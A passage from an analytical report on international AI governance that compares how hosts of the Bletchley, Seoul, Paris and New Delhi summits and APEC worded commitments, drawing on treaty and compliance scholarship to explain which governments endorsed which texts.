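However, a text can name AI and still require little of governments. The Chengdu forum statement mentions AI in almost every sentence, but it mainly encourages governments to share experience and to "consider" policies that deal with risks. Its most specific technical passage encourages support for open-source models with strong safeguards. The ministers' statement from the previous day was also broad enough to fit different national plans. Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, praised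 it for offering "context-specific development pathways", according to Guangming Online's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026).

Lu Chuanying, a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, told CCTV News (*聚焦创新、治理、普惠 《关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明》发布*, 2026) that some members had found the forum statement a very close fit with their own development goals, so he expected it to have great influence. A close fit may well make governments more willing to act, but it also lets them carry out the statement by doing what they had already planned.

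### The same promise in two forms

A host could write a promise about testing in a neutral or a specific form. These two sentences are invented.

*Neutral:* "We will work to ensure that developers assess the risks of advanced AI before release, as appropriate."

A specific commitment might read: "From 1 January 2028, each of us will require developers to give a public institute 30 days to test any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations before they release it."

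| What a government does | Neutral promise | Specific promise |
|---|---|---|
| Asks companies in a speech to test their models, but passes no rule | Kept | Broken |
| Passes the rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Kept | Broken, because models between the two figures escape |
| Lets a company release a dangerous model, trained with 10²⁴ operations, without any test | Arguable | Kept |
| Lets a company release a model after the institute has tested it for 30 days and found a serious danger | Kept | Kept |
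| Does nothing | Probably broken, but the government can say that it is still working on it | Broken on 1 January 2028 |

A government comes close to breaking the neutral promise only if it does nothing, and even then a critic would struggle to say when it failed. The terms "work to ensure", "advanced" and "as appropriate" each provide an excuse. They also make the promise easy to endorse for governments that have no testing institute or oppose new rules.

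The specific promise also has weaknesses. It doesn't cover dangerous small models, whereas the neutral sentence gives critics at least some grounds to complain about them. It doesn't oblige anyone to act on what the institute finds, so a government could keep the promise while the danger remained. The burden is also uneven, because a country without large developers could pass the rule and give up almost nothing, while the United States and China would have to impose it on some of their most valuable companies.

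A host can get the benefits of neutral wording without all of its drawbacks. It could write, "By 1 January 2028, each of us will publish an account of how developers in our country test their most capable models, and who checks the results." This sentence sets no threshold, favours no industry and should go out of date slowly. Governments could still disagree about which models count, but anyone could see whether an account had appeared by the deadline. The host would probably still lose some endorsements, because a government may object to the duty to publish even if it accepts how the text describes the technology.

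## What kinds of flexible commitment can a host offer?

A government that will not accept a duty to publish may accept a weaker version, or one whose terms it can set itself, so hosts can adjust the commitment as well as the wording. The options range from phrases that require almost nothing to treaties that create legal duties but leave some choices to each state.

### From "taking note" to a treaty

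The table lists seven forms of commitment from weakest to strongest. The examples use invented wording and all concern AI incidents, meaning accidents or misuse involving AI.

| Form | Invented wording | What it asks of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Taking note | "We take note of the guidelines on AI incidents." | To acknowledge that the guidelines exist |
| Recognising a principle | "We recognise that governments should learn from AI incidents." | To accept the idea, and perhaps hear it quoted back later |
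| Endorsing a declaration | "We resolve to share lessons from AI incidents." | To do something, at a time and in a way it chooses |
| Joining an opt-in initiative | "The states listed below will build an incident database." | To contribute staff, data or money |
| Making a national pledge | "By June 2028, each of us will announce what we will do about AI incidents." | To name its own measure and be judged by it |
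| Reporting under common headings | "Each year we will report the number of incidents, their causes and our response." | To collect comparable facts, including embarrassing ones |
| Joining a treaty with options | "Each party shall require developers to report incidents, by law or by other appropriate measures." | To accept a legal duty, but choose how to meet it |

The two weakest forms usually appear inside a declaration. A government can then endorse the whole text without committing to everything mentioned in it. The New Delhi declaration, for instance, names several voluntary documents that endorsers need not adopt.

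A government gives up nothing at first by recognising a principle, but doing so can be awkward later. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of basic principles for relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The political scientist Charles Lipson, in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), calls the text vague and notes that it gave the false impression that the United States agreed with the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence.

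The order in the table is only approximate, because a text can be strong in one respect and weak in others. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international relations, distinguish how binding a commitment is, how precise it is, and how much power it gives an outside body to interpret or apply it. *A Tale of Two Architectures* (2012) compares two binding environmental treaties that differ in precision. The convention on trade in endangered species specifies which species governments must protect and requires permits for imports and exports. The Ramsar Convention encourages "wise use" of wetlands and lets governments decide what that involves. A voluntary annual report with fixed headings could well require more work than a treaty like Ramsar.

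### National pledges under the Paris climate agreement

The best-known system of self-chosen pledges is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. The earlier Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for developed countries only. Under the Paris Agreement, every country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and the process then runs in a cycle:

1. A government submits a pledge, which it must renew every five years. Each new pledge is supposed to go further than the last.
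2. It reports on its emissions and progress, normally every two years, using common rules.
3. Every five years, governments compare their combined efforts with the agreement's temperature goals. They completed the first of these "global stocktakes" in December 2023.
4. They are meant to use the result when they write their next pledges.

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but only parts of it are binding in the ordinary sense. Rajamani's *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* distinguishes its aspirational goals from its binding "obligations of conduct". A government that pledged to cut emissions by 30% and managed only 20% would not break the treaty just by missing its target, but it would if it submitted no pledge. The French research institute IDDRI adds that a government could also be in breach if it took no national measures to carry out its pledge.

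This design helped to bring in nearly every country. But *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* describes the provisions on non-compliance as very weak, and the committee that looks into failures to comply cannot punish countries. Countries can also leave easily. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time after a year's notice and without a penalty.

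Research on whether the cycle works has produced mixed results. Raiser's systematic mapping of the literature found that the reporting rules could help, but that the information governments had submitted was poor and hard to compare. Success ultimately depended on national ambition. *The Paris Agreement's inherent tension between ambition and compliance* warns that public pressure for bigger pledges could backfire by pushing governments into promises they later fail to keep, and by eroding the flexibility that persuaded them to join. Sælen, Tørstad and Hovi raise a similar concern about the longer term in *The Ambition Trap*. Both concerns are about what may happen, and testing them will take several more rounds of pledges.

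An AI summit host could copy the cycle by asking each government to announce one measure before the next summit and report on it afterwards. Adding up the results would be harder than for climate change, because emissions can be counted in tonnes and there is no such unit for AI safety or access to computing power. Governments would therefore need to report under common headings so that their measures could be compared. Someone would also have to collect the reports, which is harder without a secretariat.

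### A treaty with choices: the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, and is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States outside Europe can also join.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must address the risks but can choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. It announces its choice in a formal declaration.

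The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three such declarations. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU said it would do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. If a bank used AI to refuse someone a loan in a state that made Norway's choice, the bank would have to meet the convention's standards on matters such as discrimination and transparency. A state that made Ukraine's choice might start with guidance for banks, but it would have to show that this adequately addressed the risk.

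The EU's choice was also convenient because it had adopted the AI Act before it signed the convention. A state that already has a similar law can take on a binding duty and change little about what it does.

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. Until the convention enters into force, it does not bind any signatory, including the EU.

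The treaty's signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China or India. Canada and Japan signed on the final day of the Paris AI summit. Council of Europe publicity counts all the G7 members, presumably because the EU signed on behalf of France, Germany and Italy, which have no entries of their own. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and Trump's opposition to global governance of AI makes US ratification unlikely. Options made the treaty easier to sign, but most signatories have not yet ratified it.

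### Why states choose non-binding texts

One of the main reasons governments choose informal agreements is to avoid ratification. Lipson adds that these agreements are quick and quiet, less visible as national promises, and easier for governments to change or abandon. He calls them the most common form of international cooperation. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) studied two databases with more than 3,000 such agreements involving the United States.

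Lipson's notes on the SALT II treaty show the attractions and drawbacks of flexible commitments. The United States and the Soviet Union signed this nuclear arms treaty in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. In March 1981 the State Department said that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviet Union did the same. The new president, Ronald Reagan, kept criticising the treaty in public. He confirmed the promise only in May 1982, and left it unclear which parts of the treaty he would observe. The arrangement kept some limits in place without a Senate vote, but it left the Soviet government unsure what it had been promised, and Reagan later accused the Soviets of violations.

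Secrecy matters less for AI summit declarations, since hosts publish them. Speed probably matters more, because a host has about a year to prepare, while the Council of Europe's convention has been awaiting ratifications for more than two years.

Abbott and Snidal put more weight on uncertainty. A government that does not know how a technology will develop cannot easily judge how burdensome a precise promise will be. A softer text lets it learn first and keep more control over its own policy. Softer texts also make compromise easier between governments with different interests. This reasoning fits AI well, but uncertainty does not always call for vagueness, since governments could instead write a precise rule and set a date for renegotiating it.

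Governments still make treaties despite the advantages of informal texts, and one possible explanation is that campaigners and other groups at home want "real" treaties. In Opinio Juris' *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008), the law professor Kal Raustiala was not convinced by this explanation, because it assumes that these groups know little about international law. It would, however, explain why soft law, meaning non-binding rules and statements, seems most common in technical fields where such groups have little presence.

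AI fits this pattern poorly, because campaigners and companies follow the summits closely, yet all the main texts are non-binding. Perhaps the most influential groups, including the largest developers, do not want a treaty. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) points out that scholars have no agreed explanation of why states use soft law. The reasons may also differ between governments in the same negotiation.

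### What high compliance can hide

In the 1990s the managerial school of international law scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that states keep most of their agreements even when nobody can punish them for cheating. They blamed most breaches on unclear rules, lack of capacity or unexpected changes, and recommended help and transparency over punishment. If they are right, a summit host can encourage states to keep their commitments, because it can offer some help and transparency even though it cannot punish them.

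The main objection comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). States choose which agreements to make, so they may keep their promises because they promise only what is easy. The article compares states to school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, so she cannot judge the cuts without knowing how hard the pieces were.

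For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit. In their numerical example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them, and if one cheats, the other withdraws its own cuts. The threat of a two-period withdrawal is enough to sustain a 5% reduction, but even the threat of permanent withdrawal cannot sustain a reduction above about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions.

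Several agreements fit the theory. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, which closely matched what both sides were planning. Limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978, when ships released three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain or turn away ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. This case also gives the managerial school some support, because inspectors could check a tank much more easily than a discharge on the open sea.

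The argument applies only where a state can gain by breaking the agreement while others keep it. A companion article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998), gives notification procedures for nuclear accidents as an example of rules that need no enforcement, because a state gains nothing by departing from them. A shared format for reporting AI incidents might work the same way. But a country could get ahead by breaking a promise to delay powerful models until someone has tested them.

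Low compliance can also mislead. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, distinguishes compliance (meeting the standard) from effectiveness (behaving differently because of it). A government that joins a human rights treaty may break it for years and still treat people better than it otherwise would have. Conversely, Russia easily met its Kyoto target because the treaty measured emissions against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed. A commitment can also be deep without being binding. *Towards a Workable and Effective Climate Regime* notes that the Helsinki Accords of 1975, a political agreement between the Soviet bloc and the West, arguably influenced states more than comparable legal texts did.

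### Do shallow agreements deepen?

Defenders of weak agreements often reply that such agreements are a beginning. Governments get used to meeting, exchange information and come to trust each other, and later accept stricter rules that they would have refused at the start. On this view, demanding enforcement too early could drive states away.

Downs tested this reply on environmental agreements. He reports that data from 21 of them cast doubt on whether the process reliably leads to deeper cooperation. In his case studies, changes in relative prices seemed to matter more than discussion. He also found a strong correlation (0.74, where 1 is a perfect match) between the depth of a set of environmental agreements and the strength of their enforcement. This does not show that enforcement produced the depth, because governments that already want to do more may also be readier to accept penalties.

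Some agreements have deepened. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Five years later governments agreed to end almost all use of these chemicals by 1996. Downs and colleagues saw little depth in the original protocol, and cited research suggesting that polluters were already willing to make the first cuts. The 1992 agreement is better evidence for the reply, but it is hard to credit discussion alone, because companies had found substitutes and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

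World trade rules became stricter and easier to enforce at the same time. Under the old system, a country accused of breaking the rules could block retaliation, and governments had authorised it only once. When the World Trade Organization replaced that system in 1995, retaliation became automatic unless every member opposed it. Enforcement weakened again in 2019, when the organisation's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments.

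APEC is a less encouraging case. Downs observed in 1998 that its early agreements were often little more than statements of principle or plans for further talks. Nearly thirty years later, its Chengdu and Shenzhen statements on technology still mostly encourage members to cooperate.

It therefore seems possible for commitments to deepen, but this is far from automatic. A procedure for revising the agreement probably helps. de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013), in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, describe arrangements built on open participation and continual updating. The Paris climate agreement has a fixed timetable for new pledges. At the AI summits, by contrast, each new host decides whether to build on the last text or start on something else.

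### Coverage, depth and compliance

An agreement can fail because too few states join, because it asks too little, or because they do not do what it asks. Tørstad (2020), in *Participation, ambition and compliance*, calls the difficulty of avoiding all three failures the "effectiveness trilemma". A simple formula shows how they interact:

effect = coverage × depth × compliance

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that takes place in participating states. Depth is the amount of change those states would make if they followed the text fully, in arbitrary units, and compliance is the share of that change they actually make. Here are three invented texts.

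| | Coverage | Depth | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text X | 90% | 1 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Text Y | 40% | 5 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Text Z | 90% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Text Z would look best in a press release, since nearly everyone joined and all who joined kept their word, but it changed nothing. Text Y has less than half the coverage and many broken promises, yet it achieves almost 50% more than text X. If compliance with Y fell below about 40%, or its depth below about 3.4, text X would achieve more.

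A text with many endorsers can still cover little of what it is meant to affect. If the aim is to affect the largest AI supercomputers, an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 90% of those machines' computing power, according to the UN panel's figures, far more than an agreement joined by every other country.

In practice, depth, participation and compliance affect each other. A host that deepens a text will usually lose some participants, and some of those who remain will find it harder to comply. Downs and colleagues note that many deep agreements have few members, but they write "We do not know" about whether states must choose between a deep agreement and a broad one.

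The formula also leaves out later changes. If the states that signed text X learned from their first reports and then doubled its depth, and compliance fell only to 80%, its effect would rise to 1.44 and exceed Y's. Even text Z could be useful if it led to a meeting at which governments agreed to a more demanding commitment. But an easy success might convince them that they had done enough.

Averages can also be misleading, because an agreement that covers 90% of the industry may give little protection if the danger comes from a single reckless developer in the other 10%. A company might even move to a country outside the agreement to avoid the rules. Partial coverage is less of a problem for sharing training or computing power, because the countries that take part can benefit whether or not the others join.

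## How did Britain and South Korea bring rival states into the first two summits?

In November 2023 the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Six months later, China endorsed neither of the Seoul texts, although Britain was again a host. Private talks probably explain China's attendance at Bletchley better than they explain its endorsement of the declaration.

### From "likeminded allies" to an invitation for Beijing

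Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day before he met Joe Biden at the White House. According to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), he used the visit to seek Biden's backing for hosting the summit. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, emphasised work with "likeminded allies and companies" and mentioned China only as one of the two countries ahead of Britain in AI.

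In August the government named two representatives to prepare the summit (UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations*). Matt Clifford ran a firm that invests in technology start-ups, and Jonathan Black had been Britain's sherpa at the G7 and G20. On 4 September they began formal talks with other countries and AI developers, and the UK government published five objectives:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
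2. a process for international collaboration on safety
3. measures that individual organisations should take
4. areas for joint research, including the testing of models
5. examples of how safe development would let people use AI for good.

None of these asked a government to pass a law, so a country could accept all five without changing its own policy much.

Inviting China was more contentious. In August the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described a dispute between Britain and Japan over the invitation (*UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit*, 2023). Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter that opposed inviting China, repeated reports that the United States and the EU had also objected. The Independent noted that relations between London and Beijing were poor, partly because a parliamentary researcher had been arrested under the Official Secrets Act. On 17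 September an editorial in China Daily, another state newspaper, objected to anything less than a full role for China (*Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation*, 2023). Two days later the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks if it excluded a leading AI nation (VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*).

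Some of the strongest opposition to inviting China came from Sunak's own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to withdraw the invitation, writing that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*). Jonathan Berry, the AI minister, replied that the summit was about safety and that Britain would share advances in AI only with allies (City AM's *UK minister*). The narrow agenda also helped Sunak at home, because he could invite China without appearing to offer it technology.

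### What is known about the talks

Most of the evidence on Britain's talks with Washington and Beijing concerns when people met. Clifford's later account is the main source for what they said.

| Date | Contact | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2023 | Sunak meets Biden in Washington | Press coverage at the time |
| 30 August | Cleverly visits Beijing | Press coverage at the time |
| 10 September | Sunak meets Premier Li Qiang in New Delhi | Press coverage at the time |
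| Before the summit | Clifford and colleagues hold talks in Beijing | Clifford's later interview |
| Before the summit | Weekly, then daily, contact with the White House and the US Commerce Department | Clifford's evidence to MPs on 8 November |
| 16 October | Date of a draft declaration that Britain sent to attendees | Leaked document |
| 2 November | Technology secretary Michelle Donelan meets Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology | Official photograph |

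In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview from early 2024, Clifford said that the talks in Beijing had been more like "pushing on an open door" than his team had expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI listed much the same dangers as their Western counterparts, including AI systems that copy themselves and AI that helps people build biological weapons. China was also keen for its academics and some of its companies to attend. Clifford had an interest in presenting the summit as a success, but this part of his account is more believable because it gives him little credit for persuading Beijing.

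The leaked draft shows more of the bargaining over wording. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes several passages from it that differ from the final declaration.

| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Where it comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
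| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| The strongest systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

Britain kept "catastrophic", the word it seems to have wanted most. But the idea that an AI system might seek influence was dropped, and "dangerous" became "harmful" or "significant". It is unclear who asked for these changes. Milligan and Deutsch report only the EU's aims, a process for collaboration and an approach that fitted its own AI legislation.

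Clifford declined to tell MPs what individual governments had said in the negotiations. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said big disagreements remained over whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to use and modify, whether "safety" should include problems such as bias and unequal economic effects, and how countries that only use AI should deal with the few that build it. He said Britain had needed to keep the declaration "relatively high-level" to find common ground with China.

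### Two meetings on the second day

Early accounts of the summit's second day, 2 November, seemed to contradict each other. Sunak chaired a meeting that Britain described as a small group of "like-minded" representatives, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and group photograph. But Wu's ministry said the next day that he had attended a ministerial meeting (Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023)).

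Clifford told MPs that there were two meetings, which explains most of this. Sunak's was for like-minded governments and AI companies, and it produced an agreement on testing models before release. Donelan's, which Wu attended, was for ministers from all 28 countries, who agreed to commission a scientific report on AI safety.

Reuters also reported that China did not back the testing agreement. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because Britain had decided early on not to discuss it with China. He said the tests concerned national security and depended on long-standing cooperation between allies. He added that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China. An official might well present an awkward exclusion as planned, but Clifford's account fits what Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said in public the day before,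 that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Clifford described the summit as having a "thin" global layer and a "thick" Western one. This let Sunak tell his critics that China was not involved in security testing, while China could say it had taken part on both days.

### What the agenda left out, and what Britain did not get

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the main agenda to the risks of people misusing powerful models, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and of humans losing control of advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international forums and national policy. According to a UK government summary, participants at events before the summit broadly accepted this focus but also raised deepfakes and disinformation.

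In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested that "nebulous long-term risks" might unite 27 countries more easily than copyright or election disinformation. They also criticised the guest list. Some participants from outside government learned they were invited a month or less before the summit, while a British visa took three weeks on average, which made it harder for people from poorer countries to attend.

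The summit still gave some attention to fairness, privacy and bias. Clifford told MPs that one session opened with a demonstration of a model that gave less ambitious advice when given clues that the user was working class. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* also lists all three subjects among the issues that governments need to address. However, none of them got its own testing agreement or scientific report.

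Britain also wanted to lead international work on safety testing. Sunak had promised the "world's first AI safety institute", which would build on an existing government taskforce, and the government said it would act as a "global hub". On the summit's first day, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American institute. Vice President Kamala Harris drew attention from the conference by giving a speech on American AI policy elsewhere. A British official told Bloomberg that the United States had told London of its plans months earlier and had timed the announcement to coincide with the summit. Even if the two governments had coordinated it, Britain had not won international backing for its institute to test everyone's models.

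Britain did get the scientific report it had proposed in a document accompanying the October draft. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), another Washington think tank, wrote that its staff had argued for an international expert panel and worked privately with Britain. According to Milligan and Deutsch, Britain also hoped for follow-up meetings every six months. The Seoul summit took place roughly on schedule, but the Paris summit came almost nine months later.

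### Two texts in Seoul

South Korea had agreed at Bletchley to co-host what the UK government called a "mini virtual summit". It became two meetings, each with its own text. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in Seoul the next day. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, was one of Britain's lead negotiators (Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*).

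| Text | Endorsers |
|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States; European Union |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | All of the above, plus Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates |

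The ten countries on the leaders' list (the G7 members, Singapore, South Korea and Australia) are the ones Clifford had named as parties to the Bletchley testing agreement. The Seoul hosts gave this group its own published text. These governments already worked together on security, and they could endorse closer cooperation, including between their safety institutes, without first settling the wording with China or India. The ministerial statement kept a larger group involved, and its title put "innovation" and "inclusivity" beside safety, a broader agenda than Britain had set at Bletchley.

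Compared with Bletchley, the ministerial list gained Mexico and New Zealand but lost Brazil, Ireland and China. Ireland's absence mattered little, since the EU endorsed the text. China did not take part in the leaders' meeting, but a South Korean official said beforehand that it would join the ministers. If it did, as seems likely, it was present for the broader text but did not endorse it.

The Chinese government does not appear to have explained this publicly. The statement's warnings about biological weapons and systems that escape human oversight are an unlikely reason, since Clifford had heard the same concerns in Beijing. China was also still discussing AI with the United States, and officials from the two countries had met in Geneva a week earlier. China may have disliked joining the wider group at a summit where a smaller group had already adopted its own declaration. It may also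 have felt less need for the summits than it had six months before.

### How much credit the talks deserve

Britain's invitation allowed China to take part in the summit and endorse the Bletchley Declaration. Sunak invited China despite objections from his party and at least one ally, and he designed the summit so that both could accept China's attendance. Bringing China in was an achievement, but it owed more to managing allies and domestic critics than to persuading Beijing.

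The Chinese government had its own reasons to take part. On 18 October, two days after the date of the leaked draft, it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for human control of AI, risk-based testing and a greater say for developing countries. Much of the Bletchley text was therefore already Chinese policy. Wu presented the initiative at the summit's opening session (China Daily), which also gave China a prominent audience for it.

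Relations with Washington were improving too. Officials were preparing for Xi Jinping's meeting with Biden in California on 15 November, during Xi's first visit to the United States in six years. Rejecting a mild text on AI two weeks before the meeting would have been awkward. But on 17 October the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and at Bletchley Wu said that all nations had a right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, a security analyst cited in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), took this as a reference to those restrictions. He also suggested that joining discussions on safety might give China time to develop its own AI.

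Clifford's explanation is similar. He thought that China "felt very behind" in late 2023, when the chip restrictions seemed to be working, and that it had regained its confidence within months. He doubted that Britain could have obtained even the Bletchley text in May 2024. He said this before the Seoul summit, where China stayed off both lists. One correct guess is weak evidence, particularly as the hosts had also changed the format. But China's governance initiative was still in place and its talks with the United States were continuing, so neither can easily explain why it endorsed a text at Bletchley but not at Seoul.

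China was absent from the Seoul lists but had not turned against the summit series. Singer (2024) noted in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* that China's leaders were repeatedly praising Bletchley by October 2024. Four months later, China endorsed the Paris statement.

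## Why did the United States refuse the Paris text and endorse the New Delhi text?

The Trump administration refused the Paris statement in February 2025 and endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Neither text was binding, and China endorsed both, so neither fact explains the change on its own. The two cases differed in the wording, the host and the time American officials had to study the draft.

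### A change of government during the drafting

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which covered five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. An Indian technology official and a French diplomat led a governance working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group met for seven months to look for points of consensus and map the field, from technical standards to ethics guidelines.

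Most of those months probably fell under President Biden. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, when the drafting was well advanced. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the European timetable. On 2 December, EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate. The Commission showed them drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, collected their comments and submitted a final version on 4 February. Trump's officials had 15 days between the inauguration and the final version.

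After that, the text hardly changed. The 7 February version, in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is almost the same as the one France published. France replaced a sentence about mapping existing areas of AI governance with one that took note of discussions in other forums. If the United States asked for larger changes in the last few days, it did not get them.

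### What Washington and London objected to

According to CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the Paris statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" are both in the title and appear four and five times, respectively, in the body. The statement also reaffirms a commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

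In his speech, Vice President Vance said that AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and attacked two EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The Paris statement mentions neither law, and Vance did not go through its text clause by clause.

In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green compared Vance's speech with the Paris statement. They suggested that some people might see ideological bias in the statement's calls for AI to be inclusive and to follow international frameworks, and that its emphasis on sustainability might conflict with the amount of energy Vance wanted for AI. They also found common ground on competition and work. Vance complained that large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors, and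 he wanted AI to raise wages. The statement warns against market concentration and supports AI that improves work.

A French analysis in Worldcrunch attributed the US refusal to the administration's worldview rather than the text's wording. It recounts that Vance left an official dinner just before China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak. But the same administration endorsed a differently worded text a year later, alongside China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, which suggests that the wording also mattered.

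Britain gave almost the opposite reason for refusing. In BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". France would have struggled to satisfy both governments on governance, because more detail would probably have made the text less acceptable to the United States. A footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI, which left less room for security, but according to the footnote, earlier summits, including Britain's own, had taken the same approach.

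Starmer's office denied that Britain was following the United States in refusing the Paris text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the refusal to Britain's strategic alignment with Washington and its existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Sustainability does not seem to have been the obstacle, since Britain signed a separate agreement on it in Paris.

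Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration also casts doubt on its official explanation for refusing the Paris text. Britain said the Paris text had too little on global governance and security, but the New Delhi declaration does not discuss global governance at all and has only one short passage on security. Britain may have lowered its expectations, or Washington's decision may have influenced it more than ministers admitted.

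### Public consultation and private bargaining before New Delhi

India had seen the difficulties in Paris as the summit's co-chair. Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke there just before Vance and called for "collective, global efforts to establish governance and standards", but the New Delhi declaration contains no such call.

AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI* reports that India prepared for the summit by collecting more than 600 responses from citizens on a government website, consulting over 500 organisations, and holding brainstorming sessions in cities including Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris. India also organised about 300 events beforehand, 57 of them across more than 25 countries. These consultations helped shape the themes of the working groups, which prepared projects under the summit's seven headings, or "chakras".

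A host can use such events to learn what people want a summit to discuss and to give foreign officials a chance to meet. But India could not learn from a citizen's comment on a website whether the White House would accept the word "safety". To find out, it needed to talk to governments privately or study their public statements.

There is much less evidence of private bargaining over the text. The fullest account is *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group. It reports that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations, and that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but it does not identify who applied the pressure. It also notes that "inclusivity" was a central theme of Modi's speech but is missing from the declaration. This is weaker evidence of bargaining,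 because the word may never have been in a draft.

According to DGA Group, the EU endorsed the declaration but withheld support for some projects that it thought duplicated the UN's work. It could do both because the declaration did not require endorsers to join the projects.

### What changed after 10 February

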